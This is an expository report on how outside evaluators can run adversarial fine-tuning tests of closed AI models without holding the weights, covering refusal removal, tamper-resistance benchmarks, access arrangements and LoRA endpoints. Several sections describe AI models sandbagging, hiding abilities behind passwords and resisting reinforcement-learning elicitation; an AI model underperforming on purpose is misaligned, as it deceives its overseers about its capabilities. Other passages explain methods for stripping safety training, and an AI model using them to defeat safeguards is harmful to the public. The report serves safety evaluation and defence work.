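# External fine-tuning tests of AI models when evaluators do not hold the weights

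## Fine-tuning tests and the risk of handing over model weights

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mainly of a very long list of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the model's output comes close to what its developer wants. A copy of the weights saved during training is called a checkpoint. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model and keep training it without limit.

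Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, and there are two main ways to do it. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies prompts with good answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to produce those answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempt, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. This suits tasks where success is easier to recognise than to demonstrate, such as breaking into a practice computer network. Either method can change every weight in the model, or can leave the original weights fixed and train only an adapter, which is a small set of added weights. A common adapter technique is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes as the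 less resource-intensive alternative to fine-tuning a full model.

Developers use these same methods to train a model to refuse dangerous requests. Further training can undo this, or give the model abilities its developer did not want it to have. In adversarial fine-tuning, testers do either of these on purpose to find out what an attacker could achieve. Outside evaluators, both private organisations and government institutes, want to run such tests, and the obvious way is to obtain the weights. Developers of closed models, which the public can use only through the developer's own service, will rarely agree to that.

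### What training shows that prompting does not

Evaluators usually test for a dangerous ability by asking the model to do the dangerous thing, or something close to it, and grading the reply. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) shows how far this can mislead. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, its researchers trained a near-final checkpoint of the larger one as an attacker might. Reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance with unsafe prompts cut refusals to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The researchers also trained the model in biology, using a web browser and specialist data. On one test of long written answers about biological threats, the released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, while the trained model scored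 above the human expert baseline.

A score of zero caused by refusals does not measure a model's ability. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement after training partly to the end of refusals and partly to better performance at biology. Testers can find the first part without training the model, by using a jailbreak (a prompt designed to defeat safety training) or, if the developer offers access, an unmitigated model (a version without refusal training or safety filters). Only training can show how much better the model could become at biology, and in this case it became somewhat better. The trained model still fell short of human experts at debugging laboratory protocols, even with training data made for that task, and it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's biology benchmarks.

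Prompting can also miss an ability because the model performs below its real level during the test, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest between two teams from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic. One team prepared five models and trained some of them to underperform unless the prompt met a hidden condition, such as containing a password. The other team had to identify which ones. After 160 person-hours of prompting, reading transcripts and examining the models' internal activity, it had classified one of the five models correctly.

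Permission to train the models raised the detecting team's success rate only to two of five. However, training on a single correct demonstration of a task brought out full performance on that task in every sandbagging model. Demonstrations of other tasks did not work, and neither did training against refusals. Scores sometimes rose in honest models too, so a rise was weak evidence of sandbagging. This matters less to an evaluator who wants to know the ceiling on a model's ability, since an attacker could give the same training. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models whose underperformance arose in another way. Their sandbagging models also all came from one base model, so the single-demonstration result may not generalize.

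People have tried to train models to resist such tampering, but *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) reports that even defences designed against it are easily overcome.

### Customers, thieves and the public

How much the result of such a test matters depends on who is in a position to train the model.

Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads data, the developer trains the model on its own computers, and the customer can then query the tuned model. A malicious customer can attack the model through the data they upload. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a training set of 1,000 examples that all followed one pattern, which taught the model to drop its safety behaviour whenever a later prompt had the matching structure. Customers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident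 while adapting it for a harmless purpose. *TamperBench* (2026), a suite of attacks for stress-testing safeguards, has a category for this kind of tampering.

The developer keeps a good deal of control over customers, though. It can inspect their data, restrict their methods, test a tuned model before they can use it, and close their accounts. It can also stop offering fine-tuning. OpenAI closed its self-serve fine-tuning to organisations that had not used it before on 7 May 2026. From 6 January 2027, active customers will not be able to start new training jobs either, but models they have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the underlying models.

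A thief with a copy of the weights faces none of these obstacles. Nobody screens the data or logs the queries, and the thief can try one attack after another and keep whichever version works best. Only the thief's own skill, data and computing power limit the damage. Wallace and colleagues, who were considering published weights, assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a seven-figure computing budget in dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. These assumptions fit a thief reasonably well too, since a group that could build the model itself would have less reason to steal it.

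Publishing a model's weights gives everyone the access a thief would get by stealing them. Hadley (2026) explains in *Guardrails Under Test* that an open-weight model is a downloadable file that anyone with enough computing power can run, adapt and pass on, and nobody can recall it. According to AISI, the developer permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve the safeguards, control who has access and withdraw the model. Misuse also takes less skill, because one competent person can remove the refusals and post the result for people who could never have done it themselves. Wallace and colleagues note that "uncensored" versions of many open models already circulate. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) accordingly accepts that tests for an open release should cover the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model, including fine-tuning.

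Once a model's weights are published, any evaluator can easily arrange a fine-tuning test, but the results come too late to influence the decision to publish. The test is more useful before publication, when there may be little time to run it. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), concerns a model that the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released on 16 July 2026, with the weights due to follow by 27 July. For a closed model that nobody outside the developer can fine-tune, the test shows only how bad a theft of the weights would be, and therefore how well the developer should guard them.

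### Access without custody

Evaluators usually describe their access by how much of the model they can see and alter. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses three grades and derives access levels from them for the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI. With black-box access, the evaluator sends prompts and reads the output, which sometimes includes the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model on their own data. White-box access gives the evaluator all the internal states and training signals, and lets them choose the loss function, the formula that defines what counts as an error during training.

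These grades of access don't specify where the weights are held. Custody means possession of a usable copy of the weights on hardware that the evaluator controls, and an evaluator can have the right to fine-tune a model, even on generous terms, without custody. Businesses already buy training on this basis. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes a service whose customers supply their own data, loss function and rewards, and send instructions over the internet to machines that the company runs. The grading above counts the use of a custom loss function as white-box access, but Tinker's customers can use one without operating any of the hardware. Charnock and colleagues similarly observe that evaluators could work through a remote interface or at the developer's premises while the weights stay on the developer's servers.

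### Why developers refuse custody

A developer that hands over model weights cannot reliably take them back. It can ask the evaluator to delete its copy and write penalties into the contract, but it cannot be sure that no other copy exists. The weights could also be stolen from the evaluator, whose defences may be weaker than the developer's. Charnock and colleagues also raise concerns about deep access in general. A malicious evaluator could use a model without refusals to help with a cyberattack, and an honest one that works for several companies could carry what it learns from one to another. They think leaks are unlikely and the risks manageable. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, agree that many of the details are legitimately confidential, but conclude that outsiders need deep and secure access because companies would otherwise be left to assess themselves.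 Companies already show sensitive material to financial auditors and to the security testers they hire to break into their systems.

The fullest catalogue of the risks comes from a taskforce of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish seven categories of risk, with weaponisation as a possible outcome, and set them against the types of access an evaluator might have. The types run from plain queries, through reading the model's internals and changing them, to system settings, training and evaluation data, connected tools, and the computing infrastructure. (Their number varies within the paper: six in the summary, seven in the main text, and eight rows in the matrix itself, where training data and evaluation data have separate rows.)

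Each pairing gets a rating. High means that the type of access is a primary mechanism for the threat and that the attack would be much harder without it. Medium means that it helps appreciably, and low that it contributes only indirectly. The two rows that bear most on fine-tuning look like this:

| Risk | What happens | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | An adversary gets a working copy, by taking the weights or by training an imitation on the model's output | High | Medium |
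| Capability reconstruction | An adversary learns enough about the training process to build something similar | Medium | Not applicable |
| Model manipulation | An adversary alters the model, for instance by planting a backdoor | Not applicable | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | An adversary gets past the safety controls | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | An error reveals sensitive material | High | Medium |
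| Credential compromise | An adversary obtains an evaluator's login details | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Access outlasts the authorised period | Not applicable | High |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | An adversary uses the model to do real harm | Medium | High |

These ratings are expert judgement, and Hurel and colleagues call the results indicative. The taskforce consulted 39 experts, including some from the leading developers, in three online workshops between October and December 2025 and individually. It also drew on published research and reported incidents. Google, which has an interest in how far developers should open up, supported the project, although the paper states that its views are not necessarily Google's. The paper covers evaluation companies and independent researchers, but not government regulators or law enforcement. A state body with its own secure facilities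 might deserve different ratings.

Hurel and colleagues conclude that the ability to change a model's internals carries the most risk of any type of access. But their risk matrix groups everything from fine-tuning to full control over the weights in one row, with no separate rating for an evaluator who can fine-tune the model but cannot copy anything out. Much of the harm in that row (poisoned data, backdoors, missing safeguards) would reach other users only if the altered model did, and a test copy does not have to be released. Misuse by the evaluator, or by someone with the evaluator's login, remains a real concern. Theft of the weights is the danger most specific to holding them, and the matrix rates it high in a different row, the one for read access.

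Only one of the incidents in the paper comes close to a case of evaluators holding the weights. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. One leak is weak evidence of how often this would happen, but it does show that after a leak the model is permanently available to anyone.

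The first recommendation in the RUSI paper is nonetheless that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation. Three arrangements aim to allow such evaluation without handing over the weights. A privileged fine-tuning endpoint is a remote interface through which approved evaluators train and query a model with fewer restrictions than customers have. In a secure research environment, evaluators work on computers and premises that the developer controls, but cannot take the weights away. In a developer-run attack, the developer's own staff carry out the adversarial fine-tuning, while evaluators specify, watch or review it.

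## What a credible test requires and whether it requires holding the weights

All three arrangements keep the weights with the developer, so the evaluator gives something up in each. Whether the loss matters depends on what a credible fine-tuning test requires.

Prompting has other limits besides refusals and sandbagging. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model accepts far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so evaluators have to guess which ones matter, and their guesses shape the result. Someone who can only send prompts cannot study the model separately from the filters around it. A developer that knows the test questions can also adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues for prompting because it carries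 less risk than deeper access and shows how the system would behave in practice. Prompting may be enough to test what users can get out of a finished product today, but it cannot settle what somebody could train the model to do, because the retrained version does not exist yet.

### The requirements

A fine-tuning test has to come close to what a capable attacker would do, and people who were not in the room need some way to know that it did. That gives six requirements:

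1. The right checkpoint, including an unmitigated one. The evaluator needs the version that the developer will release, or that a thief would find on its servers. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much in the weeks before release that the evaluator ends up testing something else. An unmitigated version matters because every hour spent on removing refusals is an hour not spent on finding out how capable the model can become.
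2. Free choice of data, objective and settings. An attacker decides which examples to train on, what counts as success, how far each update moves the weights (the learning rate) and everything else about the run.
3. Compute and time comparable to the attacker's. The EU's code of practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. A thief can take months.
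4. Repeated attempts. The evaluator needs enough runs to keep the best result, as an attacker would.
5. Faithful execution. The training that the evaluator ordered has to be the training that took place, in full and on the agreed model.
6. Secrecy for the evaluator's test material. If the developer sees the questions and the grading scheme in advance, it can train for them. The evaluator's training data may need protection too, since a dataset that makes a model dangerous is useful to anyone who wants a dangerous model.

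The checkpoint, the freedom to choose, the budget and the number of attempts mostly determine whether the attack was strong enough. Faithful execution mainly concerns whether an outsider can verify what happened, and secrecy helps to show that the developer did not prepare for the test. A test can easily be strong or verifiable without being both. A developer's own staff know the model better than anyone and have the most computing power, so they can mount a strong attack that no outsider can confirm. An evaluator can also watch every step of an attack that was too weak to find anything. Charnock and colleagues mention that OpenAI once gave METR, an independent evaluation group, an attestation that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR had to take this on trust, even if the internal tests were excellent.

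### What a negative result is worth

If testers give a model a dangerous ability by fine-tuning it, an attacker with the same means could do the same. A failed attempt does not rule this out, because someone else might succeed with better data or another month of work. A test therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* makes this point about the worst behaviour that testers find by prompting, and it also applies to fine-tuning.

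More testing will not turn the lower bound into an absolute limit. A large enough training run can teach a model things it didn't know, so someone with a big enough budget could probably make any capable model dangerous. A useful claim has to specify the attacker's resources, for example that nobody with a given amount of computing power and a given kind of data could tune the model past the threshold.

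How much a negative result should reassure anyone then depends on how often the test catches a dangerous model. Suppose an evaluator thinks, before testing, that there is a 30% chance that such an attacker could tune the model past a danger threshold. Suppose also that the test never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 300 would be dangerous. A test that catches 90% of them misses 30, so 730 models pass, of which about 4% are dangerous. A test that catches only half misses 150, so 850 pass, of which about 18% are dangerous. Passing the first test cuts the odds of danger to a tenth of their earlier value, while passing the second halves them. In general, for a prior probability *p* and a catch rate *s*, the probability of danger after a negative result is *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*).

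The same calculation can account for doubts about verification. If there is a one-in-five chance that the developer of a dangerous model cuts the run short or substitutes another model, so that the test finds nothing, the catch rate of the 90% test falls to 72%. The probability that the model is dangerous after the test finds nothing then rises from about 4% to about 11%, with no change to the design of the attack. An evaluator who cannot rule out a faulty run therefore has to discount even a very strong test.

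Repeating the test can lower the figure again. Three independent attempts that each catch half of the dangerous models would bring it down to about 5%. But attempts on the same model are rarely independent, so the reduction is usually smaller. If all three use the same poor training data, they will probably all fail.

The assumption of no false alarms also needs care. In their sandbagging games, Taylor and colleagues found that training on one winning game of tic-tac-toe took most models close to a perfect score. The opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves it had seen. *TamperBench* reports a different problem. Tuning Qwen3-8B purely to comply with harmful requests lowered its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning from 59% to 18%. The tuned model would answer almost anything, but it had lost much of the ability that would have made its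 answers useful. An evaluator can guard against both errors by testing on tasks absent from the training data and checking that the model's general ability has survived.

### The argument for custody

With custody, an evaluator could simply do what a thief would do. The argument that nothing less will serve has three premises:

1. The attacker of concern holds the weights.
2. A valid test must allow whatever that attacker can do.
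3. No arrangement without custody allows that.

If all three are true, a valid test requires custody.

The claim about the attacker is right when the weights are stolen or published, the cases where training matters most. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attacker, who controls the data, the objective, the settings and the length of the training run. The attacker also has the advantage of moving second, because the developer must settle its defences before release, while the attacker can study the result before deciding how long to train.

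An evaluator does not need to hold the weights to test what a customer of a fine-tuning service could do. The customer works through the developer's interface, so the evaluator needs roughly the same access. Good security is a weak reason to skip the test, even for a developer that neither publishes its weights nor sells fine-tuning and therefore believes that hardly any real attacker could train the model. The developer needs the test to know how well to guard its servers.

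Fine-tuning a model also gives evaluators information about what attackers could do with prompts alone. *Model Tampering Attacks* applied eight methods for removing hazardous biological knowledge to a Llama 3 model with eight billion weights. The researchers saved eight versions from each method, added a model another team had published, and attacked all 65 with five kinds of prompt attack and six kinds of tampering. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. AISI then contributed a prompt attack it had kept secret from the other researchers, and fine-tuning matched or beat that attack on 60 models.

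For seven of the eight methods, the best tampering attack beat the best prompt attack by more than 20 percentage points. The original model, for example, answered 70% of a set of multiple-choice questions correctly, and the version stripped with a method called ELM answered 24%, about the same as guessing. The best prompt attack raised that score to 38%, so an evaluator who relied on prompts would have concluded that ELM worked fairly well. The best tampering attack raised it to 71%. None of the fine-tuning attacks used more than 16 training steps or 128 examples, which is probably too little to teach the subject afresh, so most of the knowledge must have still been in the model. Every version derived from the same small model, so the exact figures may not hold for larger ones.

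A test can be valid without allowing everything the attacker can do. Nobody can try everything, even with the weights, so no test has ever been valid if that is the requirement. An evaluator may also have advantages that a thief lacks, such as an unmitigated model, internal documentation and engineers who answer questions. An evaluator might make up for a missing option by testing harder in other ways, just as builders test structures under loads several times greater than they expect in use.

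It is easier to defend the weaker premise that a valid test must include any option whose absence would change its result. Experiments must determine which options those are.

### Which options change the answer

To measure how often a test catches a hidden ability, researchers need models that they know have one. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training them to imitate a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. The researchers used the password to measure each model's real ability. They then fine-tuned the model without the password and measured how much of the hidden ability they recovered. Most of the models had about seven billion weights, which was small even in 2024.

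The quality of the training data mattered far more than the amount. On tasks with long answers, such as programming, one good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden ability, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations from a weaker model left performance short of the real level no matter how many the researchers used. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude, and Greenblatt and colleagues concluded that the results were weaker evidence than they appeared to be. An evaluator who may upload any data but has nobody who can write good answers faces the same problem, which becomes more serious as models overtake the experts who would write them.

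The training method can matter as much as the data. When Greenblatt and colleagues had no good demonstrations and could only mark answers right or wrong, they used reinforcement learning. It recovered most of the hidden ability in programming and in explaining bugs. It did worse in mathematics because the locked model rarely produced a correct solution, and reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior that the model already shows sometimes.

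That weakness is more worrying if a model avoids good answers on purpose. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform during reinforcement learning on biology and AI research tasks. The models resisted the researchers' attempts to bring the ability out, but supervised training on good examples recovered it quickly. Monitoring could detect the behaviour, and the researchers had trained it in deliberately, so the experiment does not show that ordinary models do this. They also found, however, that current frontier models sometimes reason explicitly about holding back when they have enough information about their own training. An evaluator who can use only reinforcement learning could therefore see no improvement in a capable model and have no way to check that result.

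Supervised training also has limits. Taylor and colleagues note that demonstrations from one model may disrupt another model's reasoning style, and that for open-ended work such as research there may be no reference answer to imitate. The evaluator then has to use reinforcement learning, which needs a reliable way to judge the output, and some tasks lack that too. An evaluator therefore needs both methods, and may find that neither works well for the hardest abilities.

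In the sandbagging games, the detecting team had the weights from the start but was limited by time, with only 80 person-hours for the round in which it could train the models. Oak, one of the two sandbagging models, underperformed only on hacking exercises. The team never got round to training it on a hacking demonstration, and it left another model completely untrained. After the game, the researchers found that training on a single demonstration would have raised Oak's score on those exercises by about 35 percentage points, which they think would have exposed it. The team got most of the models wrong, even though it had the weights and a technique that worked. With ten models and one detecting team, the games are too small to yield a catch rate, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge, but they do show that evaluators who hold the weights also need enough time to use them.

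The largest measured effects come from the strength of the attack. These experiments test whether training can remove a model's refusals, and most use StrongREJECT, which gives a score from 0 to 1 for how fully and convincingly the model answers harmful requests. *TamperBench* attacked 21 models in nine ways. For each pairing of model and attack, it ran 40 trials with different settings and kept the most harmful result that reduced the model's general ability by no more than a tenth. All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. One attack was the most effective on 14 models and others did better on the remaining seven, although the leading attacks had similar results.

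They also compared a full-strength attack with a deliberately weak one, limited to 64 training steps and a dataset in which only 2% of the examples were harmful. The weak attack brought an undefended Qwen3-8B to a score of 0.56, but it brought a version defended by Booster, which had been tuned to withstand exactly this attack, to only 0.07. The full-strength attack brought the same defended model to at least 0.82. An evaluator whose interface capped the number of steps and filtered the data would have seen the 0.07 and might reasonably have called the defended model safe.

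Zloczower and colleagues changed only the length of the attack. They applied six defences to four open models and trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at three different learning rates. They measured each of the 72 runs at 21 points. In every run, the model's harmfulness score was higher at the end than at the start, by 0.37 on average. On one of the Llama models, at the highest learning rate, the defended versions ended within 0.013 of the undefended one. However, one defence kept one model's score low throughout, and in several runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability. Even so, a shorter test would often have made a defence seem to prevent an increase in harmfulness that it had only delayed.

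Zloczower and colleagues take a simple precaution against this from older research on attacks against image classifiers and similar systems. The tester plots success against effort and checks whether doubling the effort still makes a difference. An evaluator can do this without the weights if the developer allows long runs and measurements along the way. A flat curve does not prove that the defence works. Zloczower and colleagues describe how a defence might place the model on a kind of plateau, where training achieves little for a long time and then suddenly a great deal. A flat curve for one attack also doesn't show whether another would succeed. Earlier work by Qi and colleagues had overturned the published results for two defences by changing details such as the random seed, the learning-rate schedule or the prompt format.

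*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that models whose developers filtered their original training data appear to withstand more adversarial fine-tuning than earlier work had tried. If that is right, a short test of such a model would provide almost no evidence about what a patient attacker could do. Only a long test could show whether the safeguard lasts or just takes longer to remove.

Who runs the attack also seems to matter. *TamperBench* cites a review which found that papers proposing these defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training steps. When other teams test the defences, the best resist several hundred. Even honest people may attack a defence they built less inventively than a rival would. A developer that attacks its own model is in much the same position.

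The size of these effects may not carry over to dangerous abilities in a frontier model. Teaching a model to comply with harmful requests is much easier than teaching it to do difficult and dangerous work, and when OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss for biology, the gains beyond the removal of refusals were modest. Most of the experiments on refusals also used models of eight billion weights or fewer. *TamperBench* includes a few trials on models of 32 and 70 billion, with similar outcomes. The weaker premise does not depend on the size of the effects. Poor data, the wrong training method, too little time, a cap on steps and a single choice of settings each changed the answer in at least one experiment, so an arrangement that imposes any of them needs a good argument that it is harmless.

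### What custody would add

Keeping the weights on the developer's machines does not require any of those restrictions. Casper and colleagues describe "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. In their comparison of access levels, this one allows every technique that works on the model itself, including fine-tuning. Only copying the parameters, which is not a test, requires more access. This is the most serious objection to the argument for custody because, if correct, it means an evaluator can have the attacker's options without possessing the weights.

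An evaluator who may run any program next to the weights could write one that steals them, so the developer has to restrict either the programs or their output. Real access will therefore always fall somewhat short of the definition's "any process". Tlaie and Farrell (2025) adopt the same category in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*. They acknowledge that remote evaluations are open to theft and manipulation, and they consider work on the developer's premises preferable but not yet feasible.

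For fine-tuning, though, the shortfall may be tolerable. Someone who fine-tunes a model mainly sends inputs, as Tinker's customers do, and needs little back beyond the model's answers and a record of how training went, whereas studying its internal workings requires receiving large amounts of internal data.

Defenders of custody can reply that generous access is possible but rare. An interface offers only the options its designers thought of. It may allow only adapter training, or exclude some way of changing the model that an attacker would try first. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, observe that people who hold the weights can combine attacks and search over them in ways that a remote interface does not allow, and they find that success rises with the number of attempts. A developer can also withdraw access halfway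 through a test, or take a week to approve an unusual request. These are good reasons to distrust particular arrangements, but the third premise is that every arrangement must fail, and they do not show that. A developer could remove most of these problems by offering more options and more time.

Custody also helps less with the six requirements than its defenders tend to assume. An evaluator with a full copy of the weights still depends on the developer to supply the right checkpoint, and cannot tell from the weights alone whether customers will get the same model. Custody does not provide the hardware needed to train a frontier model. Few evaluators own such hardware, and they might well manage more and longer runs on the developer's machines. Custody does not guarantee enough time before release either, since the developer can send the weights a week before the launch.

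Holding the weights lets an evaluator choose the data, objective and settings, and make as many attempts as its resources allow. The evaluator can also be certain how the fine-tuning was carried out, because it starts the run and can inspect it at any point, though readers of the published result still have to trust the evaluator. It can also keep the training data and test questions secret, because they never leave its own computers.

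A willing developer can give an evaluator the freedom and the attempts it needs through a good interface. Certainty about the model and its training is harder to provide this way, and so is secrecy for the evaluator's questions. When training runs on the developer's hardware, the evaluator relies on the developer's software for a record of what happened, and its questions pass through machines the developer controls. More assurances from the developer do not help an evaluator who doubts them. That evaluator needs an independent way to check the model and the training, or an observer both sides trust.

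## Fine-tuning through a privileged endpoint

An endpoint is an internet address where one program sends requests to another. Several companies run fine-tuning endpoints for paying customers, and a privileged version for evaluators could use the same infrastructure under different rules. Charnock and colleagues call this structured access, meaning an interface that lets outsiders do more with a model while guarding against misuse. They credit the proposal to a 2023 paper by Bucknall and Trager, among others.

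### One job, from upload to answers

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether training on a few hundred expert answers would make a closed model better at planning biology experiments. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes the process for customers. The evaluator writes a text file in which every line holds a prompt and a good answer, uploads it, and starts a training job by specifying the file, the model and the training method. The evaluator can also set the number of passes through the file, the number of examples in each update, and a multiplier for the learning rate.

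Before training starts, the developer's system checks the data. Under OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, automated screening begins as soon as the customer starts the job. On Microsoft Azure, a job with harmful data fails, and the customer gets a message naming the kinds of harm, such as violence or self-harm.

If the data pass, the developer trains the model on its own machines, which takes minutes or hours. The tiny job in OpenAI's worked example finished in about 15 minutes. The developer then tests the result. OpenAI grades the tuned model's behaviour in 13 categories, including harassment and advice on illegal acts, and blocks the model if too many answers in any one category fail.

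A model that passes gets its own name, and the evaluator can prompt it like any other model on the service but never receives the weights. OpenAI also keeps the checkpoints from the last three epochs, so the evaluator can check whether the model was still improving when training stopped.

### Sending a dataset or writing the loop

In this design, which could be called a job endpoint, the customer supplies data and a few settings, and the developer's software does everything else. Customers can use only the training methods the developer provides. OpenAI, for example, offers supervised training, reinforcement learning, and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

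For reinforcement learning, the customer uploads prompts and a grader, a program that scores each of the model's answers. The grader must use methods that OpenAI supports, such as matching text or asking another model to judge. A training file can hold at most 50,000 examples. OpenAI warns that the method cannot help with a task the model never succeeds at, so an evaluator may need to do supervised training first.

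OpenAI's customers could not easily combine supervised training with reinforcement learning. *Protecting Safeguards from Fine-tuning* (2025), from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, listed the models that customers could fine-tune that November. They could use supervised training on three versions of GPT-4.1 and reinforcement learning on o4-mini. An evaluator therefore could not train any listed model on demonstrations and then reward its successes.

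A loop endpoint gives the evaluator much more freedom. The evaluator writes the training program and runs it on an ordinary computer, and the program calls on the company's machines only for the heavy calculations. The clearest example is the service described in Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker*, which has a handful of basic operations:

1. The program sends a batch of examples and names a loss function. The server runs the model on the batch and computes the gradient, which gives, for every trained weight, how much a small change would raise or lower the loss.
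2. The program asks the server to update the weights, and chooses the learning rate for that step.
3. The program requests samples, meaning answers from the model in its current state.
4. The program saves a checkpoint, to query or to continue from later.

Supervised training repeats the gradient and update calls until the evaluator stops. For reinforcement learning, the program first requests several answers to each prompt and scores them on the evaluator's own computer. It then sends the answers and scores to the server, which updates the model to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. Thinking Machines Lab's *Loss Functions* lists one built-in loss for supervised training and three for reinforcement learning. The program specifies a loss with each call, so an evaluator can train a model on demonstrations and then switch the same model to reinforcement learning.

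The evaluator can also write a loss function that nobody at the company has thought of. Thinking Machines Lab's *Custom Loss Functions* explains how this works without the function ever leaving the user's computer. The server runs the model on the user's text and returns log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probability that the model gave to each token (a word or part of a word). The user's program computes the loss *L* from these log-probabilities ℓ₁, ℓ₂, and so on. It then works out how sensitive the loss is to each of them, *g*ᵢ = ∂*L*/∂ℓᵢ, and sends those numbers back. By the chain rule of calculus, the gradient for the weights θ is

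∂*L*/∂θ = Σᵢ *g*ᵢ · ∂ℓᵢ/∂θ

The server can compute the right-hand side without knowing *L*, by treating the *g*ᵢ as fixed numbers and taking the gradient of the sum of *g*ᵢℓᵢ. The extra pass through the model increases computation by half, and a step can take up to three times as long.

A custom loss on Tinker can use only log-probabilities, so an evaluator cannot write one that directly targets the model's internal states. Thinking Machines Lab's *TrainingClient* also lists no operation for switching off an attention head or adding a signal halfway through the network. Tinker trains only adapters, but a privileged endpoint can also support full-parameter training, in which every weight can change. Fireworks AI and Together AI, two companies that rent out computing for AI models, offer it through similar interfaces. Together AI lets the user choose between adapter and full-parameter training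 when opening a session, according to its *API Reference*.

| Kind of attack | Job endpoint (OpenAI, Microsoft) | Loop endpoint (Tinker and similar) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training | Yes, on screened data | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | On o4-mini, with a supported type of grader | Yes, with any score the evaluator can compute |
| Custom loss function | No | Yes, if it uses log-probabilities |
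| Full-parameter training | Not at Microsoft, which trains adapters | Not on Tinker, but Fireworks AI and Together AI offer it |
| Changes to internal states | No | Not among Tinker's listed operations |

Tinker fine-tunes open-weight models, so Thinking Machines Lab has few secrets to protect in them, and customers can download the weights they have trained. A developer of a closed model could copy Tinker's design but would have to leave out the option to download weights.

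### How much an adapter can change

Most of a language model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Full-parameter training of a matrix with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns adjusts about 67.1 million numbers. LoRA leaves that matrix, *W*, as it is and adds the product of two thin ones:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

If *B* has 8,192 rows and 32 columns, and *A* has 32 rows and 8,192 columns, each contains 262,144 numbers. Together they contain 524,288, or 0.78% as many as the original matrix. The adapter's rank is 32, as in the introductory example of Thinking Machines Lab's *Tinker Cookbook*. The rank limits the number of independent directions in which the adapter can shift the matrix's output. Doubling the rank doubles the adapter's size and roughly doubles the amount of training data it can absorb.

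Training an adapter also saves memory. Adam, the usual rule for turning gradients into updates, keeps two running averages for every trained number, so full training of this one matrix requires storing another 134 million numbers, while the adapter requires about one million. A developer can also keep a single copy of the original model in memory and attach different adapters for different users. After a test, the developer can remove the evaluator's dangerous version by deleting a comparatively small file.

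Companies that sell adapter training think customers lose little by using it. Thinking Machines Lab believes LoRA performs as well as full training for many important uses, especially in reinforcement learning. Microsoft says LoRA makes models simpler to tune without significantly affecting their performance. Both companies have an interest in customers believing this, and neither statement is about eliciting a frontier model's most dangerous behaviour.

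Adapters should do well in reinforcement learning because a whole attempt at a task may yield only one score, so even a long run gives the adapter little information to store. Supervised training can give it much more, since each example supplies a target for every token of the answer. An adapter should therefore fall short first when the data contain more information than it can hold, such as when an attacker trains a model on a large specialist library.

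If that is right, adapters are probably enough to remove refusals or bring out an ability the model already has, because earlier experiments needed few examples to do either. If an adapter fails to teach the model a large body of new knowledge, that is weaker evidence that nobody could. This limitation matters most when a developer has filtered dangerous material out of the original training data, because an attacker would then have to put much of it back.

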